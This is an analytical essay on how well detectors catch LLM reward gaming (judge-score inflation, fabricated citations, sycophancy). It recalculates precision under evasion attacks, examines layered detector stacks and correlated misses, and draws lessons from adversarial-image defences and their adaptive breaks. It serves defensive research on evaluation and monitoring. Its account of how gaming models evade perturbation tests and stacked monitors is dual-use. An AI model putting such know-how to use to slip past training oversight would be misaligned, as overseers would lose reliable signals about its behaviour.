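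A detector's precision can fall sharply when the events it looks for are rarer. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used one detector to find economic announcements from jumps in the price of a stock-index future. Its precision was 100% on the Federal Reserve's scheduled meeting days, all of which had an announcement, and 91% on the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had one. It was only 18.3% on a wider set of business days, about 10% of which had one. Averaging the first two results would have given a prediction of 95.5% for the third.

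The formula also gives the base rate of the outputs a detector was measured on, given its precision, recall and false positive rate. Akter and colleagues published the top three rows of the table below, and the other rows are calculated from those.

| | No evasion | Models told how the detector works |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Recall | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.1% | 12.3% |
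| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 15.4 | 5.6 |
| Implied base rate of gaming | 15.7% | 25.7% |
| Precision if 15.7% of outputs are gaming | 74.2% | 51% |
| True alarms per 1,000 outputs at that rate | 124 | 108 |
| False alarms per 1,000 outputs at that rate | 43 | 104 |

The two published precisions therefore seem to come from sets with different amounts of gaming, with more in the attacked set, which kept precision up while the detector got worse. With the base rate held at 15.7%, precision falls by 23 points instead of eight, and a flag is about as likely to be wrong as right. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) recommends this kind of adjustment for classifiers in general, restating precision at a fixed reference base rate so that a change in the mix of cases isn't mistaken for a change in the classifier.

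The higher base rate is plausible, since the experimenters had told the models to game. Still, 25.7% is above the highest rate in the paper's 32 ordinary conditions, 22.4%. The calculation also assumes that all three figures in a column come from the same outputs. If Akter and colleagues measured the false positive rate on a separate honest set, the implied base rates would be meaningless, although the likelihood ratios would still hold for those outputs.

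The uncertainty about the baseline matters less. If the false positive rate before the attack was 6.2%, the implied base rate is 18.5%, close to the 19.3% gaming rate in the condition with the same precision and recall. At that base rate, precision would fall from 74% to 56%. The same calculation barely changes the judge-transfer results. At a base rate of 15.7%, precision is 67% when models trained against GPT-4 face the Llama judge, and 70% when models trained against Llama face the GPT-4 judge.

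The published 65.9% is correct, in that a developer whose model started gaming a quarter of its answers would see about that precision. But it is a poor measure of how the attack affected the detector. If half the outputs had been gaming, the weakened detector's precision would have been about 85%, well above the 74.2% measured before the attack.

### Why honest outputs set off more alarms

Akter and colleagues don't explain why the false positive rate rose. Better disguise should lower recall, but it can't by itself raise the false positive rate, which depends only on the outputs that raters labelled honest. Unless the researchers changed the threshold, either those outputs were different under the attack or the raters used a different standard for what counts as honest.

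The way G is calculated may partly explain the rise from 5.1% to 12.3%. Fine-tuning affects everything a model writes, so a model that learns to keep its scores stable under rewriting may also shrink both sensitivities in its honest answers. G is a ratio, so when both sensitivities are close to zero, small random variations in the judge's scores determine its value. If the sensitivities were only normally distributed noise of equal size, and ε were negligible, G would exceed the 0.6 threshold roughly 30% to 45% of the time, depending on how much of the noise they shared. If the sensitivities were only noise in around a quarter of honest outputs, this alone could account for the rise.

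Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with a ratio in their price data. When they divided each of 335 price responses by its own reference movement and averaged the results, they got 0.40, but dividing by a pooled reference gave 0.10. Days when almost nothing happened dominated the first average because they had the smallest denominators. Ignoring G when both sensitivities are tiny would probably remove some false alarms, but it would also miss any gaming that leaves both sensitivities small.

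Failed gaming is another likely source of false positives. A model instructed to game the judge will sometimes produce an odd answer that doesn't fool it, and raters might label that answer honest because its score isn't inflated. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparable pattern in detectors that look for agents under an attacker's control. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, 21.8% of runs in which an attack had failed, and 38.7% of harmless runs that closely resembled attacks. A single false positive rate is an average over different kinds of honest work, so it changes with the mix. This may partly explain why the rate was 3.2% for honest improvements and 12.3% under attack.

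Some of the extra alarms may have been correct. People also find well-disguised gaming harder to recognise, and any case that the detector caught but the raters missed would count as a false alarm. Akter and colleagues don't report how well the raters agreed on the attacked models' outputs. Low agreement would make this explanation more likely.

### What each kind of mistake costs

With gaming at 15.7% of outputs, a reviewer checking every flag would read about 212 of every 1,000 outputs under the attack, up from 167 without it, and would find about 16 fewer real cases. That is wasteful but tolerable if a person makes the final decision.

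False alarms do more damage when the response is automatic. Akter and colleagues' score penalty starts when the detector flags more than 10% of a batch. A large batch of honest outputs would normally stay under that limit at a false positive rate of 5.1%, but at 12.3% false alarms alone would exceed it. The penalty would then apply almost continuously, whether or not the model was gaming. An honest model would learn to avoid whatever triggers the detector, which probably means using fewer headers and lists even where they help the reader.

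When the detector misses gaming, the output keeps its inflated score and training reinforces the gaming. The attack raised the detector's miss rate from 21.4% to 31.3%.

Experiments with faulty answer-checkers allow a rough comparison of the harm done by false alarms and by missed gaming. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic and planted errors in the program that graded the answers. The paper calls a wrong answer that the checker rewards a "false positive", which for a gaming detector corresponds to missed gaming. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models abandoned the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly, but accuracy levelled off below normal. When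 the accepted word was "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy collapsed.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report 0.6% accuracy after that collapse, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. Across the 58 studies they reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning, while wrongly rewarded answers that a policy could learn to reproduce led to plateaus or collapse. In some studies, wrongly rejected answers also lowered final accuracy.

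For training, missed gaming is usually the more dangerous mistake, but the danger doesn't depend only on the miss rate. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. If the 31.3% of gaming that escaped was a random selection, the main effect would be a weaker penalty for gaming. If it was all one kind of gaming that survives reformatting, training would favour that kind, and the detector would miss more and more. Akter and colleagues don't break down the missed outputs by type, so we can't tell from their results which case is closer to the truth.

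*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of training with a checker that makes random errors. Training moves in the right direction as long as the checker accepts good answers more often than bad ones, and its speed depends on the difference between the two rates. For a gaming detector used as a checker, that difference equals recall minus the false positive rate. Calculated from the published table, the difference fell from 73.5 to 56.4 points under the attack, so under this model training would slow down but not reverse. This estimate is optimistic because deliberate evasion produces errors that are not random.

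Random errors can be fairly harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a coding model while randomly reversing the test results for whole groups of answers. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered average reward by less than one point, although their confidence intervals allow for a larger loss. They caution that overall error rates don't describe what a policy learns from, and that their experiments can't settle whether precision or recall matters more in general.

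### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Under the attack, recall fell to 68.7% and the false positive rate rose from 5.1%, so neither figure alone captures the whole loss. A developer who could tolerate flagging 5.1% of honest outputs before the attack can presumably tolerate no more afterwards. Getting back to that rate would take a stricter threshold, which would lower recall further.

Akter and colleagues don't publish the scores needed to calculate how far the attack lowers recall at a fixed false positive rate. A rough estimate is possible if the detector's scores for honest and gaming outputs are assumed to follow two normal distributions with equal spread. On that assumption, recall at a 5.1% false positive rate drops from 78.6% to about 50%. The assumption can be checked against the published results at only one point, a threshold of 0.8 without an attack. It predicts a false positive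 rate of 1.9% there, while the reported precision of 88.3% and recall of 64.1% imply about 1.6%. So the attack may have lowered the detector's recall by nearly 30 points, about three times the drop in the published figures.

Other fields already report detectors in this way. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives recall at a 1% false positive rate, because flagging authentic media is harmful and a detector with a good average score can become unusable at a strict threshold. An average score was also misleading in the hijacked-agent study. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a random attack above a random harmless run 87.9% of the time. But at a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks, with attacks making up 2% of runs, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

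Any such figure also needs a confidence interval. For HACKTRACE, Jiang and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the test problems 2,000 times. These intervals measure how much the results depend on the choice of problems, but not how the results would change with a different policy.

Fixing the false positive rate works only if the honest outputs used to set the threshold resemble those the detector will face. If Akter and colleagues kept the same threshold throughout, it flagged 5.1% of honest outputs before the attack and 12.3% during it. A developer would have to reset the threshold using honest outputs from the current policy, which requires new human labels. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers measure both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training and give confidence intervals. For an evasion test, researchers could reset the threshold before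 the attack and after each round to keep the false positive rate the same, and report recall each time.

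## What happened when more detectors were added

Akter and colleagues also ran the evasion test with more detectors. They added correlation tracking to the perturbation test, then the reasoning check, and finally a hardened judge, whose instructions are designed to resist known kinds of gaming. They say that precision "recovers" to 78.1% with all four, higher than the 74.2% they measured before any attack.

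The precision, recall and false positive rates below are theirs. The last two columns apply the base-rate formula to them.

| Detectors in use | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Precision if 15.7% of outputs are gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% | 78.6% | 5.1% | 15.4 | 74% |
| Attack: perturbation test | 65.9% | 68.7% | 12.3% | 5.6 | 51% |
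| Attack: plus correlation tracking | 70.1% | 72.3% | 8.9% | 8.1 | 60% |
| Attack: plus reasoning check | 73.4% | 75.1% | 7.2% | 10.4 | 66% |
| Attack: plus hardened judge | 78.1% | 74.3% | 6.8% | 10.9 | 67% |

With the base rate held at 15.7%, the full stack's precision is about 67%, and its likelihood ratio gets only a little over halfway back to its old value. In every 1,000 outputs, the full stack would raise 117 correct alarms and 57 false ones, compared with 108 and 104 for the perturbation test, so most of the benefit is in fewer false alarms. This still matters because, at a false positive rate of 6.8%, a large batch of honest outputs would normally stay below the 10% threshold for the automatic score penalty.

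Recall at a fixed false positive rate shows a similar pattern. Assuming again that detector scores are roughly normally distributed, the perturbation test under attack has a recall of about 50% at a 5.1% false positive rate. Adding correlation tracking raises recall to 62%, and adding the reasoning check raises it to 69%, where it stays when the hardened judge is added. Recall was 78.6% without an attack, so the extra layers restore about two-thirds of the recall lost to the attack.

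Correlation tracking and the reasoning check each raised recall and lowered the false positive rate. Changing a threshold moves both rates in the same direction, so these two detectors seem to have added real information. The hardened judge lowered recall by 0.8 points and the false positive rate by 0.4, about what a slightly stricter threshold would have done. Published precision still rose by 4.7 points at that step, but the formula implies that the share of gaming in the sample also rose, from 20.9% to 24.6%. If that share had stayed constant, the hardened judge would have raised precision by about one point.

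Akter and colleagues don't give sample sizes for these rows either. If each row is based on 300 outputs, the fall in the false positive rate from 12.3% to 6.8% is about two standard errors, and the rise in recall from 68.7% to 74.3% is less than one.

### Why human ratings catch other kinds of gaming

The combined detector caught most of the 450 outputs that gamed the judge without relying on layout. It caught them almost entirely because of correlation tracking. This result is the best evidence for how the layers help each other.

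| Share of gaming caught by | Fabricated citations | Sycophantic agreement | Confident hallucination | Gaming that depends on layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation test | 18.3% | 11.7% | 14.2% | 76.4% |
| Correlation tracking | 71.4% | 67.1% | 69.8% | 48.2% |
| Combined detector | 74.6% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 79.1% |

The perturbation test compares the judge's scores only with one another, whereas correlation tracking compares them with human ratings. A person who looks up a fabricated citation and can't find it will rate the answer low, while the judge's score stays high.

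It is less clear why correlation tracking did so much worse on gaming that depends on layout. People may also like headers and bullets a little, in which case their ratings would partly follow the judge's scores.

Akter and colleagues argue that gaming of this kind necessarily makes the judge's scores diverge from true quality, and that the tracker detects the divergence. But scores can diverge without the correlation falling. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding the same amount to every score in one set leaves it unchanged. If people rate five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the judge rates them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the correlation is perfect even though the judge overrates every answer by two points.

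The correlation falls when the bias B in J = r + B + ε varies from answer to answer, but a constant B doesn't affect it. The tracker may therefore work best while a gaming habit is spreading, when some answers have it and others don't. Once the policy uses the habit in every answer, the correlation could rise again. Also tracking the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings would fix this with little extra work, as long as both use the same scale.

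The recall figures for correlation tracking are also hard to interpret, because a correlation describes a group of outputs and Akter and colleagues don't say how the tracker decides which ones to flag. If it flags everything from a suspicious checkpoint, it will catch a lot of gaming but also wrongly flag a lot of honest work. This test can't measure false alarms because all 450 outputs were gaming.

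### Comparing each stack with itself

The 74.2% baseline comes from a three-part detector, but the stack that reached 78.1% has four parts. A fairer comparison uses the same stack with and without an attack. Akter and colleagues report the missing results for three of the four stacks in their ablations and method comparisons. The likelihood ratios without an attack are based on an assumed gaming rate of 17.1%, the overall rate in the labelled set.

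| Stack | Precision and recall, no attack | Precision and recall, attack | Likelihood ratio, no attack | Likelihood ratio, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation test and correlation tracking | 70.1%, 72.8% | 70.1%, 72.3% | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| Plus reasoning check | 71.7%, 75.2% | 73.4%, 75.1% | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| Plus hardened judge | 78.9%, 79.1% | 78.1%, 74.3% | 18.1 | 10.9 |

The attack barely changed the published precision of any of these stacks, and the three-part detector's precision rose slightly. But the likelihood ratios fell by 29%, 15% and 40%. If the three-part detector's true baseline is the higher pair of figures, 74.2% and 78.6%, its ratio fell by about a third instead of 15%.

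The attack may also not account for all of the drop from 74.2% to 65.9%. If the 65.9% is for the perturbation test alone, part of the drop could have come from leaving out the other two detectors. Akter and colleagues don't report how the perturbation test does alone, without an attack, on the full mix of gaming, so we can't tell how much of the drop the attack caused.

The hardened judge helped less when someone was trying to evade detection. It raised the likelihood ratio from 12.3 to 18.1 without an attack, but only from 10.4 to 10.9 under the attack. At a 15.7% base rate, the attack lowers the four-part stack's precision from about 77% to 67%, although the published figures show a drop of less than one point. All this assumes that the result Akter and colleagues list as their test "plus hardened judge" also includes correlation tracking and the reasoning check, which they don't state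 explicitly.

One possible explanation is that the hardened judge's instructions cover known kinds of gaming, and a model trying to hide its gaming produces fewer recognisable examples. It's hard to say more, because Akter and colleagues don't explain how they turn the judge's quality score into a flag for gaming.

A hardened judge may be more useful for preventing gaming than for detecting it. In ordinary training, it reduced the share of gamed outputs from 19.2% to 12.4%. At 74.3% recall, that reduction would cut undetected gaming from 49 outputs in every 1,000 to 32. Precision would fall despite this benefit, because gaming would be rarer. It is unclear whether the reduction would last through longer training against the hardened judge.

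### What the models were trying to evade

Akter and colleagues describe the attack on the full stack in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the models try to evade the perturbation test, and the other detectors catch some of the gaming it misses. In another, the models optimise against every detector in the stack. The first description also omits the reasoning check, which is included in the published results table.

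If the models were trying to evade only the perturbation test, the 78.1% shows how well the stack works when one of its detectors is targeted, with no attempt to evade correlation tracking or the hardened judge. The result is much stronger evidence for layering if the models were trying to evade every detector in the stack.

The appendix supports the weaker interpretation, because the descriptions and instructions it mentions concern only the Evaluator Stress Test. It doesn't mention similar instructions for the hardened judge, or explain how a model could keep its scores in line with human ratings it never sees.

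The numbers weakly support the stronger interpretation. If the same outputs had gone through larger and larger stacks, the share of gaming would be the same each time. The implied shares are 25.7%, 22.4%, 20.9% and 24.6%, and rounding can't explain the differences. The results therefore seem to come from different sets of outputs, as they would if the attacks were separate. But the shares could also differ because Akter and colleagues calculated precision and the error rates on different samples. Until they clarify the procedure, it is safer to treat the result as a test against models that had studied only the perturbation test.

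Shihab and colleagues also claim that layered detectors keep precision above 78% under white-box evasion in reinforcement learning, but none of their figures supports this. The only number that matches is the 78.4% precision they measured without an attack in the earlier version of the paper. In that version, they warned that agents may learn to evade detectors and left detectors that adapt to such evasion for future work.

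The closest evidence comes from an experiment that removed the six reinforcement learning detectors one at a time, since a detector that a policy evades completely is not much better than a missing one. Removing the detector for specification gaming, the category that accounts for 39.8% of cases, lowered recall only from 81.7% to 79.8%, so the other five detectors evidently caught most of the same episodes. Precision fell further, from 78.4% to 72.1%, even though removing one detector is only a mild substitute for an attack.

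### How much the detectors' misses overlap

The case for layering depends on multiplying small probabilities. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten, where harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. Harm then occurs once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated, the same as with a single technique.

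Akter and colleagues' results give a rough idea of where their stack falls between these extremes. On gaming that depends on layout, the perturbation test misses 23.6% of cases and correlation tracking misses 51.8%. If the misses were independent, about 12% of cases would get past both, so flagging whatever either detector flagged would give a recall of about 88%. The combined detector's recall was 79.1%, only 2.7 points above the 76.4% that the perturbation test reached alone.

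The comparison is rough because the combined detector takes a vote among three detectors, and a vote can overrule a correct flag. False alarms fell by nearly half in the evasion test, which shows that the vote overrules some flags. If one detector's flag were enough, adding detectors could never reduce false alarms. The gap between 79.1% and 88% could therefore come from shared misses, the voting rule or both.

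Akter and colleagues make a stronger claim than independence, calling the two detectors' failures "anti-correlated". This is true across types of gaming, since the perturbation test is strong on layout and correlation tracking is strong on the other types, but it may not be true within a type. If each detector tended to catch the layout tricks that the other missed, flagging on either would catch more than 88% of them, but nothing they report suggests that it does. For the other three types, independence predicts a recall of 71% to 77%, close to the observed 71% to 75%. But correlation tracking alone comes within about five points of those predictions, so the agreement is only weak evidence of independence.

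*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly measured how often different checks miss the same actions. The checks review an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before they run: a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that a good check should block, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.4% of actions, close to the 1.3% they actually did. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. By Yang's measure, any two judges were worth only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers.

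A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, the rules missed 13.9% of the actions and the judges missed 13.3% on average. Yang took each possible group of three of the four judges and added either the rules or the fourth judge. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. When referrals counted as catches, the rules caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21. Improving the rules' coverage of cloud systems cut their miss rate by a fifth, but the improved rules caught no more of the actions that the groups of judges had missed.

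This fits the pattern in Akter and colleagues' results. The hardened judge, another language model reading the same text as the ordinary judge, added little under attack. Human ratings, a different source of information, helped more. The parallel is only suggestive, since Yang's checks approve single actions and faced no attacker who adapted to them. A model that knew the 174 rules could presumably word an action so that none of them matched. A check can also make too many mistakes even if they are independent of other checks' mistakes. Without any attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a set covering areas they weren't written for.

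How researchers attack a stack also affects how independent its layers look. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked safeguards for chat models separately and then as an assembled system. Attacks on an assembled stack of six succeeded on 57% of harmful requests, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate results. Much of the correlation between the safeguards arose because some requests were easier than others for any attacker. Gaming detectors could have the same problem if some kinds of gaming are harder to detect by any method.

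Their results also show that when any layer can block an answer, false alarms can rise more than the layers' separate results predict. Of 100 harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one of seven safeguards when each ran alone. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Akter and colleagues' vote avoids some of these false alarms, but it also gives up some of the recall gained by layering.

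When measurements like these don't exist, a developer can at least ask which conditions would make several layers fail together. Dung and Mai did this for seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. They judge that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels share five of the seven weaknesses, largely because all three build on the same training process. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which reads and edits a model's internal activations, have only one weakness in common. Dung and Mai based these judgments on argument rather than experiment and call them highly uncertain. They suggest that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

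By that reasoning, human ratings are probably the most valuable layer in Akter and colleagues' stack. But they share a weakness that Dung and Mai identify in other defences, which is that checking an answer may be no easier than producing it. If a policy learns to make confident false claims that raters can't check, the judge's scores and the human ratings will rise together, so the correlation between them will hold. Reformatting the answers won't remove the claims, and a hardened judge may well accept them. Akter and colleagues' 450 test cases can't show how often this happens, because people had already recognised all of them as gaming.

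## An earlier test of layering: combined detectors for altered images

In 2017, image-recognition researchers tested layered detectors against attackers who knew about them. The attackers used adversarial examples, in this case images altered slightly to fool a classifier but not a person. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find such an alteration by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's answer.

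Most early defences against altered images had failed, so He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences would produce a strong one. They studied two ways of simplifying an image, a group of specialist classifiers, and three detectors that other researchers had designed separately.

### Feature squeezing

The two simplifications come from a detector called feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, describe. One reduces the colour depth, which at the extreme makes every pixel of a grey image black or white. The other smooths the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The detector runs the classifier on the original and on each simplified copy, and each run produces a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. The score for a copy is the sum of the absolute differences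 between its list and the original's:

score = Σ |pᵢ(original) − pᵢ(copy)|

This ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when they have nothing in common. The detector flags the image if the highest score among the copies exceeds a threshold.

The Evaluator Stress Test has the same structure. Both detectors make a change that shouldn't matter and check whether the verdict changes. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 when the image is reduced to black and white, and a good answer is still good when its bullet points are removed. Both detectors rely on the change disrupting whatever fools the classifier or judge.

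The simplifications complement each other. Reducing the colour depth removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues found that reducing the colour depth caught 90.3% of successful adversarial examples and smoothing caught 86.8%. Together they caught 98.2%, close to the 98.7% or so expected if their misses had been independent, with a false positive rate of 4%. Layering helped less on photographs. On the CIFAR-10 set, the best single simplification caught 83.6% of attacks and a combination of three caught 84.5%.

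These attacks were all static. An earlier version of the detector did better, with 99.74% accuracy on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial digits. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported 98.8% on digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks then known, which were also static.

### When the attacker knew every layer

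He and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the classifier, its parameters and the defence. They measured how often the attack succeeded and how much it had to distort the image, since a detector is still useful if an attacker can evade it only by ruining the image. They measured distortion as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

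The attack succeeded on every image they tried against feature squeezing and the specialists. It also defeated the three separate detectors, although the paper gives no success rate for that test. The average distortions were:

| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest member alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simplifications | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Two simplifications | Photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
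| Specialist classifiers | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors | Photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On images of digits, feature squeezing more than tripled the distortion an attacker needed, but reducing colour depth alone produced most of that increase. Adding smoothing raised the required distortion by only 23%, even though the two methods had looked almost independent in the static tests.

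On photographs, the attacker needed less distortion to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone. An extra layer can't make the same detector easier to evade, so the two tests probably weren't quite comparable. The attack on colour reduction alone had to get the simplified image mislabelled, while the attack on the combination had to get the original mislabelled and keep the classifier's outputs on the copies similar. The altered photographs had an average score of 0.168, slightly less suspicious than the 0.225 average for unaltered ones.

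The specialist defence uses one classifier for all ten digits and 20 others that each cover only some of them. If they disagree, the system treats the image as suspect. Warren He and colleagues found images that every relevant classifier labelled as the same wrong digit, with 81% more distortion than an undefended classifier required. That figure probably overstates the specialists' benefit, because the attacker had to produce a particular wrong digit, while the undefended figure seems to come from easier attacks that accepted any wrong digit.

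The three separate detectors raised the distortion by about 60%, to a level that He and colleagues still call imperceptible. One was a classifier trained to recognise altered images, another did the same from the network's internal activations, and the third measured how unusual an image's activations were. The combination flagged an image if any of them did. He and colleagues also built attacks against one detector at a time and checked whether they fooled the others:

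| Attack tailored to | Fooled the image classifier | Fooled the activation classifier | Fooled the unusualness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activation classifier | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Unusualness measure | 21% | 18% | 100% |

They suggest that the combination was weak because attacks transfer from one detector to another. This explains why the unusualness measure added so little to the other two. But the image classifier would have caught 79% of attacks by someone who knew only about the unusualness measure. Layering therefore protected against an attacker who had studied one layer but failed against one who targeted all three.

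If Akter and colleagues' models were trying to evade only the perturbation test, the full stack's 78.1% precision is comparable to the bottom row of this table.

### The dispute over distortion

Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper, where they ran the attack on their newer detector, whose threshold was about 100 times stricter. The attack succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong label counted, and on 44% or 24%, depending on the label, when the attacker needed a particular one. They also objected that the attacker could change any pixel by any amount, which often made the digit unrecognisable. When they limited each pixel change to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less.

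The stricter threshold was an improvement, but the test with limited changes is weak evidence because the attack searched without that limit, and Xu and colleagues cut its changes down afterwards. An attacker who knew the limit would have searched within it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later showed that stronger settings of existing attacks could get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

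Xu and colleagues also tried making the detector unpredictable by randomly varying its cut-off between black and white. This lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. When the attacker prepared for several cut-offs at once, the rate rose to 46.5%, regaining more than half of the drop, though the images became more distorted.

### Later tests of image defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them. The detectors had relied on features of particular attacks, which a new attack could avoid.

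The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 included one that closely resembles the Evaluator Stress Test. This defence adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's scores shift too much. Its developers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. Against an adaptive attack, it detected 17% when it used one kind of noise and only 10% when it used ten kinds. A stronger attack reduced detection to 0%.

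Using more kinds of noise probably hurt detection because each extra check added another chance of a false alarm, so the developers had to make every check less sensitive to keep the false positive rate fixed. The Evaluator Stress Test avoids this problem by averaging over its variants, but a stack that flags an output whenever any layer does would still have it.

Another of the thirteen defences combined two checks and was meant to ensure that evading one would trigger the other. One check rejected images whose label changed too easily under noise, and the other rejected images whose label was too hard to change. Tramèr and colleagues found images that passed both, reducing the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without triggering either check. Akter and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they call their detectors' failures anti-correlated. Opposite weaknesses help only if no output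 can pass both tests, and nobody has shown this for gaming detectors.

Three more defences were ensembles of classifiers. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 57% to under 5% for one, from 48% to 0% for another, and to 1.5% for the third. The defence that held up best was a set of ten detectors trained on adversarial examples. In one configuration, its accuracy fell from 55% to 37% at a 5% false positive rate. This suggests that making each detector stronger may help more than adding weak ones, although a single classifier trained on adversarial examples did even better.

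The developers of these defences had often run their own adaptive tests by reusing an attack designed for another defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend designing a simple attack for each defence and aiming it at the weakest component. Results against older attacks, even adaptive ones, should count only as a basic check.

They also believed that this work could not be automated, which now looks doubtful. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had language models try to break published image defences on their own. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, and both models are now well behind the frontier. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

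Language-model developers have been slow to learn from this history. Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that adaptive testing of language-model defences was worse than it had been for image defences a decade earlier. Expense is becoming a weaker reason to skip such testing, since *AutoDojo* (2026) offers a cheap adaptive test for defences against planted instructions (prompt injection). Some of the ten defences it tested still gave protection, especially those that rely on the design of the system around the model.

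### Why detection is hard in theory

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting an altered image is closely linked to labelling it correctly, though many researchers had assumed detection would be easier. Given a detector that either correctly labels or rejects any image altered by up to size ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly labels those altered by up to ε/2.

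If the detector accepts an image, the classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches for an accepted image within a distance of ε/2 and outputs that image's label. Such an image always exists, because the unaltered original is within that distance. Any image the classifier finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

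The search is far too slow to use, but the proof can be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much better than any that existed. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a level of distortion where the best known classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing's results on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, implied at least 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier. Tramèr thinks the figures were this high mainly because most of the developers had tested only against static attacks. The proof makes these claims hard to believe but doesn't rule them out, because slow classifiers might conceivably be much better than fast ones.

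The proof doesn't apply directly to gaming, because it requires a consistent measure of distance, and changes such as removing headers have no obvious one. But a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion. If a detector caught all gaming and rarely flagged honest work, a developer could combine it with the judge by giving every flagged output a low score, and no policy could game the combined judge. Claims of an evasion-proof gaming detector therefore deserve as much doubt as claims of an ungameable judge.

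Newer theory is somewhat more encouraging for defenders. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove, under several cryptographic assumptions, that a defence which does extra computation after seeing an input can be stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. Feature squeezing and the Evaluator Stress Test both do this kind of extra computation, but feature squeezing still failed, so the theorem is no reason to trust a particular detector.

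Image defences remain unsatisfactory in practice. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training on adversarial examples still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Defences with mathematical guarantees typically cover only very small alterations, so an image can be changed by more than the guarantee covers without a person noticing.

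Defences have done somewhat better against adversarial patches, which are altered regions of an image that mislead systems for locating objects. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks beat many defences but that complex or random ones held up relatively well, which it attributes to attackers' difficulty in optimising against them. Tramèr and colleagues found that this kind of difficulty had often stopped a defence's first attackers but not later ones, so a better attack may still beat these defences.

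### How far the comparison with gaming holds

A policy has a harder task than an image attacker in some respects. The attacker can calculate how every pixel affects both the classifier and the detector, and often needs only a wrong label. A policy writes words, which it can't adjust by tiny amounts, and its answer has to make sense and keep its inflated score. Changes that get the answer past the detector may also lower that score. The models in Akter and colleagues' test had only a description of the detector, so it is not surprising that they didn't defeat it completely.

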